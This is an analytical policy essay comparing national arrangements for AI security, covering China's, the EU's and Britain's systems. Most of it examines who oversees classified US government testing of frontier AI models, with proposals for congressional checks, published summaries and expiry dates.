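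The drawback of separation is that intelligence has to cross an organisational boundary before the defenders can use it. It's hard to say how much this matters. Germany and France suffer serious cyber attacks, and so do Britain and Australia, and the differences between them probably have more to do with budgets and old computers than with which minister runs the cyber agency.

### China's shared system

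The Cyberspace Administration of China is both a government regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission led by Xi Jinping. Under rules it issued with six other bodies in 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Security here includes political content, so a model's answers must not undermine state power. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, grades the security of networks and investigates cybercrime. The Ministry of State Security is responsible for foreign intelligence and domestic counterintelligence.

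A 2021 rule requires software makers in China to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded that these reports also reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft has suggested that the rule helps explain why Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws. A 2017 law also requires organisations to support intelligence work.

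The system avoids some American problems. Officials don't depend on a company's willingness to cooperate, and clearance problems don't stop them from warning an AI developer about a foreign spy. But a researcher who cares about foreign users of the software has good reason to keep quiet about a flaw or publish it abroad. The American clearinghouse for software flaws raises a milder form of the same worry.

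### The European Union

The EU has no signals intelligence service, and its treaties leave national security to member states. The AI Act, its main AI law, excludes military and national security uses. The AI Office in the European Commission supervises the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must protect their models and the physical infrastructure behind them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines, while the British institute can only request developers' cooperation.

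ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports national agencies such as the BSI and ANSSI. Since September 2026, makers of digital products have had to tell national teams and ENISA about flaws that attackers are actively using, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

If a foreign intelligence service tried to steal the weights of a French developer's model, the AI Office could ask whether the company had protected them properly. It couldn't discover the plot, and French intelligence wouldn't have to tell the EU about it. The EU has the legal powers that Britain's institute lacks, but it doesn't have the institute's intelligence partners.

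### How allies write guidance together

Joint guidance on AI is voluntary. Usually one agency writes a draft and sends it to partner agencies, which comment on it and get approval from their own lawyers and managers. The agencies that agree put their names on the cover and publish it on the same day.

Different agencies lead joint guidance on different subjects. CISA and Britain's NCSC led the 2023 guidelines on developing AI securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed, including Germany's BSI and France's ANSSI. In 2025 ANSSI led an analysis of AI risks. Because every partner has to approve the text, the advice tends to be general. A warning about one supplier's equipment, for example, might embarrass a government that had just bought it.

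The AI testing bodies cooperate through a separate group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026. They compare methods because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if they let it run for different lengths of time. Britain also agreed with Australia in May to share findings about what models can do and to carry out joint research, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. It issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

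### What would carry over

The location of the leading companies matters more than the design of the agencies. The United States can call in the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, buy their products and restrict their exports. France has Mistral, and Britain has Google DeepMind in London, but DeepMind's parent company is in California. The June export controls showed that Washington could cut off a foreign tester as easily as a foreign customer. So other governments couldn't judge unreleased models as the NSA does unless American companies, or American officials, agreed.

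A country's size affects the choice between one agency and two. New Zealand has few people who can take apart a foreign intelligence service's hacking tools, and splitting them between two organisations might leave neither with enough. The United States can staff separate teams, so the argument for a single agency is weaker there. It also already has a civilian cyber agency, CISA. Moving CISA into the NSA to copy Britain would require new laws, reorganise a depleted workforce again and remove the one place where a company wary of the NSA can report a flaw.

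Some of the smaller legal rules would be easier for the United States to adopt because they don't depend on who runs the cyber agency. Congress could copy Canada's requirement for a written request, which would let NSA specialists work on a developer's network after a theft without giving them a general right to enter. Australia's limits on how agencies use volunteered information could also cover AI incident reports.

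The British approach to testing would be the most useful thing for the United States to copy. It would be fairly cheap, since CAISI could do the work with a budget closer to the British institute's and some staff on loan from the NSA. CAISI would also have an advantage, because the AI companies are in its own country and want to stay on good terms with its government.

Smaller countries may do better to use Britain's results than to build their own testing centres, and Burnham has offered other governments the institute's expertise. Estonia or New Zealand could then learn within days that a new model can take over a company network, and warn its hospitals. But Britain can test closed models only while American companies, and perhaps the American government, allow it.

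## Who checks an intelligence agency's work on AI?

When Britain's AI Security Institute set up a practice network incorrectly, it disclosed the mistake when it published the results. If NSA testers made the same mistake on a classified network, only people with the right clearances could catch it, and most of them would have to ask to see the test first.

Most American regulators work in the open. If the transport department wants a new standard for car brakes, it normally publishes a draft with its reasons, gives the public a month or two to comment, and answers the serious objections. A carmaker that still thinks the rule is unreasonable can ask a court to strike it down. The law that sets up this procedure exempts military and foreign affairs functions.

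Intelligence agencies have a different system, in which a few trusted people review secrets on the public's behalf. Congress built most of it after a Senate investigation in the 1970s found that the NSA had spent decades reading Americans' telegrams. Both chambers set up intelligence committees, and the law requires the executive branch to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on surveillance inside the United States. Inspectors general investigate their own agencies, and a privacy board reviews counterterrorism programmes.

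These bodies could see very different amounts of the classified hacking test that Trump ordered in June.

| Who | What they could see of the test | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | The questions, threshold and results, if they ask or the NSA briefs them | Hold closed hearings, cut funding, change the law |
| NSA inspector general | Nearly everything the NSA holds | Investigate, recommend changes, publish a short summary |
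| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors | Whatever the agencies agree to show its cleared staff | Report to Congress, often in a secret and a public version |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Normally nothing | Rule on surveillance, including surveillance that uses AI |
| Ordinary federal courts | Relevant documents, if a case gets that far | Overturn an unlawful decision |
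| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Little, because its subject is counterterrorism | Publish reports and advice |
| The developer | Its own results, if officials share them | Decline to take part |
| Everyone else | Nothing | Ask under the freedom of information law, and probably get a refusal |

The congressional intelligence committees look like the strongest formal check, but agencies may not have to tell them about tests of commercial models, because such testing may not count as an "intelligence activity". A company would also struggle to challenge the "covered" label in court, because the label has no legal consequences for a judge to undo. Anthropic could sue over its supply-chain designation because it lost business as a result.

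Some of the other overseers are weaker than they were. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the defence department's, and removed three members of the privacy board, leaving it without a quorum. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by dismissing the inspectors general but didn't reinstate them.

### What the June order leaves out

Two weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order required no unclassified reports to Congress, gave the GAO no role and kept the threshold for covered models secret. She contrasted this with drug approvals and car safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and courts or journalists can eventually see the records.

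She is right about the reports. Trump didn't tell officials to report on the testing to anyone outside the executive branch, and he set no end date for the programme. She is also right about the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and suggests that Congress consider how much else the order leaves open.

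Her point about the auditors is weaker. The GAO gets its powers from Congress, so a committee can request an audit even if the president doesn't mention the GAO. But intelligence agencies have long resisted GAO reviews, and a sentence telling officials to cooperate would have helped.

Hickok also suspected that developers without security clearances might never learn how their own models scored. Trump did tell officials to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". But the officials who run the test decide what is appropriate, and under another clause nobody can enforce the order in court.

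She would have preferred a public standard run by CAISI, the civilian testing centre. That alone wouldn't have guaranteed openness. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't provide for public transparency either. CAISI published some results voluntarily and stopped when officials told it to. A legal duty to publish would probably matter more than which agency runs the test.

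### Is there anything to hide?

Hickok accepts that publishing the test itself would help attackers. But that doesn't justify hiding how many models the government has tested.

A commentary in Semafor agrees with the critics that secret testing doesn't inspire confidence, but argues that officials aren't concealing a good method, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". Nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe, just as nobody in the 1920s knew how to make flying safe, and the companies know far more than the government. On this view, the framework mainly gives officials early knowledge of what's coming, which it makes sense for them to keep private.

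The comparison with aviation better supports openness. Flying became safer partly because investigators published the causes of crashes, so mechanics elsewhere could learn from them. If the government's method is still crude, outsiders could help improve it, and publishing an outline would reveal little. The commentary is more persuasive about the head start, since a spy agency that learns something a few months before everyone else has a real advantage.

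### Did NSPM-11 remove privacy protections?

EPIC, a privacy group, has two main objections to NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. One is that Trump abolished President Biden's rules and put nothing comparable in their place. Biden's rules banned some uses of AI, listed "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum precautions for them. Biden had also told the defence department and the intelligence agencies to review their privacy and civil liberties rules with the Justice Department, according to Biometric Update's *White House issues policy directive on defense, intelligence use of AI*.

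In NSPM-11's section on accountability, Trump barred the agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance ...", and made commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. But unlawful surveillance was already illegal, and the section does not specify whether an analyst may run face recognition on film of a protest.

The answer may be in the separate policy on AI in national security systems, which Trump wanted to match the civilian rules where appropriate. Those rules require testing and human oversight for high-impact uses, so a policy that followed them closely would restore much of what EPIC found missing. EPIC wrote four days after Trump signed the memorandum and couldn't have known what officials would do. The public also can't check whether the classified annex contains exceptions.

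EPIC's other objection is that Trump's memorandum refers to laws that protect the privacy of American "citizens", when surveillance law also protects permanent residents. A memorandum can't take that protection away, and Trump also told agencies to respect the Constitution, which also protects many noncitizens. But officials write training slides from documents like this one, and a new analyst might learn the wrong rule.

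### Does early access help domestic surveillance?

Hickok worries that the government gets privileged access to models trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary people. The early access itself probably adds little, because the NSA could wait a few weeks and use the commercial version to look up information about, for example, a schoolteacher in Denver.

The data the agency already has and the rules for searching it matter more. Under Section 702 of the surveillance law, the NSA collects the messages of foreigners abroad, including their conversations with Americans. Before his confirmation as director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton told senators in writing that officials must follow procedures approved by the surveillance court when they search this material for information about an American (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*,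 2026).

Those procedures suit an analyst who types a name into a search box. If she instead asks a model to read last month's messages and describe anything suspicious, it might summarise an American's private conversation although nobody had searched for him. The court would have to decide in secret whether that counts as a search for an American, which is a hard legal question.

Another gap in oversight is the data that agencies buy. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that the government conducts a search under the Fourth Amendment when it gets someone's phone location records. Clayton told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the ruling applies to intelligence agencies. Asked whether the ruling limits their use of commercially available data, he said he would have to review their practices.

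AI security gives agencies a tempting reason to buy such data. An agency could buy a city's phone location records and use a model to find phones that regularly travel between an AI company's office and a foreign consulate. That might expose an engineer recruited by a foreign service, but the agency would also have tracked thousands of people whom nobody suspected of anything.

Trump may have increased the risk with a less noticed part of NSPM-11, which gave the defence and energy departments, the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to start sharing data and models with one another. Each agency may have collected its data lawfully for its own purpose, but a model that can read all the agencies' data together could learn much more than any of them expected.

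### Foreign customers

Hickok argues that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems, and that few foreign businesses will want to rely on models that the United States can cut off overnight. The June export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the worry about losing access is reasonable, although the Commerce Department imposed those controls, not the NSA.

A "covered" label means that a model is unusually good at hacking. Customers aren't being asked to treat it as a mark of quality, so the first worry is partly mistaken. A bank in Madrid is more likely to wonder what the NSA did during the weeks when it had the model to itself. The order gives the agency access but no power to change anything, though that may not reassure customers who remember the Dual_EC random-number generator.

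Developers could help by stating publicly that the government had returned or deleted its copy of a model and had not asked for changes. Customers could give such a statement some weight, because a false one would be a serious legal and commercial risk for the company. Tests by a foreign institute, such as Britain's, would give customers more assurance.

### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

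As chair of the Super Intelligence Force since October, Clayton also leads "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions" (summary of DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

Several laws and orders limit what American intelligence agencies can do at home. The CIA has had no police or internal security powers since its creation in 1947. Since 1978 the government has generally needed a court order to wiretap a particular person in the United States for intelligence purposes. Under an executive order from 1981, intelligence agencies may collect information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

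None of this clearly stops a director of national intelligence from chairing a committee on AI and jobs, and the position gives him no power over companies. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton told CNBC the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. The task force also set up committees on incident reporting, infrastructure and law enforcement, which its three vice chairs run.

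It is harder to decide how to handle information that the task force gets from the consumers and religious organisations it is supposed to consult. Suppose a mosque in Michigan writes to complain that a company's chatbot is collecting details about its members. Such a letter is ordinary for a policy committee, but Clayton, who chairs this one, also oversees 18 intelligence agencies. He may not intend to pass the letter on, but a written rule that keeps the task force's files and staff separate from his intelligence office would mean the mosque didn't have to rely on that.

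The case for choosing Clayton rests largely on the task force's need to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). A director of national intelligence can read the secret reports behind each department's argument. If the Commerce Department says that a model is too dangerous to sell abroad and the Treasury says that China already has something as good, Clayton can find out what the intelligence agencies think before anyone decides. An ordinary White House adviser might have to rely on what the departments told him.

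Clayton has also run a regulator, as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He has no background in the tech industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026), but he could hire people who have one. Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) reported that, two weeks into the job, he had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington, from people who have to work with him.

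### Assessments that suit the policy

Clayton now promotes a policy and supervises the analysts whose findings might undermine it. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", AFP reported. He has also argued against a pause in AI development because other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). If analysts concluded that China's best models were 18 months behind and falling further back, the case against slowing down would be weaker. The analysts and the managers who edit their work would know this, and "18 months" could become "possibly less than a year" without anyone ordering the change.

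His predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, intervened more directly. In May 2025 she dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after the council produced an assessment that undercut Trump's legal argument for deporting some Venezuelans. Her office said she was removing politics from intelligence. Whatever her reasons, the council's analysts could conclude from the timing that contradicting the president might put their jobs at risk.

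In his opening statement, Clayton told senators that his duty was to provide intelligence in a "timely, objective, and independent" manner (Clayton, 2026, *Statement of Jay Clayton*). In his written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he said that his public statements would always reflect the agencies' current assessments. But when senators asked whether he would publicly correct a senior official who made false claims about foreign interference in elections, he promised only that the president, other officials and Congress would get accurate assessments.

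That is a reasonable position for someone who only runs intelligence agencies, but Clayton also heads AI policy. In that role he speaks publicly about China's progress and the danger of falling behind, and listeners can't tell whether they are hearing an intelligence finding or a political argument. He could reduce the confusion by having the council's chair present intelligence on foreign AI to the task force and by sending the same paper to the intelligence committees.

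In May the Senate committee approved a bill that would require the agencies to promptly share with Congress their analysis of how adversaries use advanced AI. When asked to help enact it, Clayton made a general promise to work with the committee.

### Congress since the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They don't take control until January, so they have so far produced mostly letters, proposals and promises of subpoenas.

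House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Her standards would put NIST, a civilian agency, back near the centre of the work.

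Much of the attention has gone to Nvidia and chip exports instead. In October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Senators questioned Huang in early December, and both parties want tighter controls on chip exports. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Congress may act on chips before the session ends.

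A bill to change the NSA's role would be much harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing".

But Congress can investigate without the president's signature. *AI After The Midterms* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, lists the voluntary review of new models among the likely subjects and notes that committee chairs can issue subpoenas and ask the GAO or an inspector general to investigate. Congress also controls funding. The Treasury hadn't specifically requested any for its software-flaw clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service, so lawmakers could offer some in exchange for regular reports.

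Lawmakers first have to agree on who will question the agencies. The classified test involves the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and NIST, and different committees oversee each of them. A select committee on AI could look at the whole programme. Lawmakers complain about the agencies' turf battles, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues report that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, hasn't taken a position on a joint committee.

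### Checks that would keep the test secret

Agencies already publish unclassified summaries of secret work, including the yearly count of software flaws disclosed to their makers. A one-page summary of the AI testing, published every six months, could give:

- how many models officials tested, and how many they labelled as covered;
- how long the longest review took;
- how many developers declined to take part;
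- whether the threshold had changed;
- how many models companies delayed or withdrew after talking to officials.

None of these numbers would help a hacker. The last one would also help show whether the NSA has been quietly slowing down releases, as one press report claimed in December.

Outsiders with security clearances could check the parts that have to stay secret. The surveillance court already works with cleared lawyers, whom it has been able to appoint since 2015 to argue for privacy in important cases. Without them, the judges would hear only from the government. A similar panel of AI specialists could review disputed test results, and a developer that thought its model's score was wrong could ask the panel to check it. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for independent assessors would also help, although the defence department would choose them.

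Audits are the most popular proposal, but nearly all of them would examine companies. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, and her institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Those audits wouldn't show whether the NSA had treated two developers alike. The GAO could check by comparing the records of, say, four reviews to see whether the testers gave each model the same time and tools.

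Expiry dates would force officials to revisit decisions they might otherwise leave alone. Trump used some in NSPM-11, such as the one-year limit on contract exceptions, and told agencies to review their AI guidance annually, but he put no expiry dates in the June order. Congress could require the testing programme to end after three years unless it votes to renew it. Section 702 also expires unless Congress renews it, which leads to a public argument about surveillance every few years. A useful programme could lapse because Congress is busy, as the law on sharing cyber information did in 2025.

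Individual labels could also expire, perhaps after a year. The British institute estimates that open models are less than a year behind closed ones at hacking. A model that the NSA labels as covered in March 2027 may therefore be no more dangerous by the end of that year than one anybody can download. The label would then only restrict or embarrass the company that volunteered for the test.
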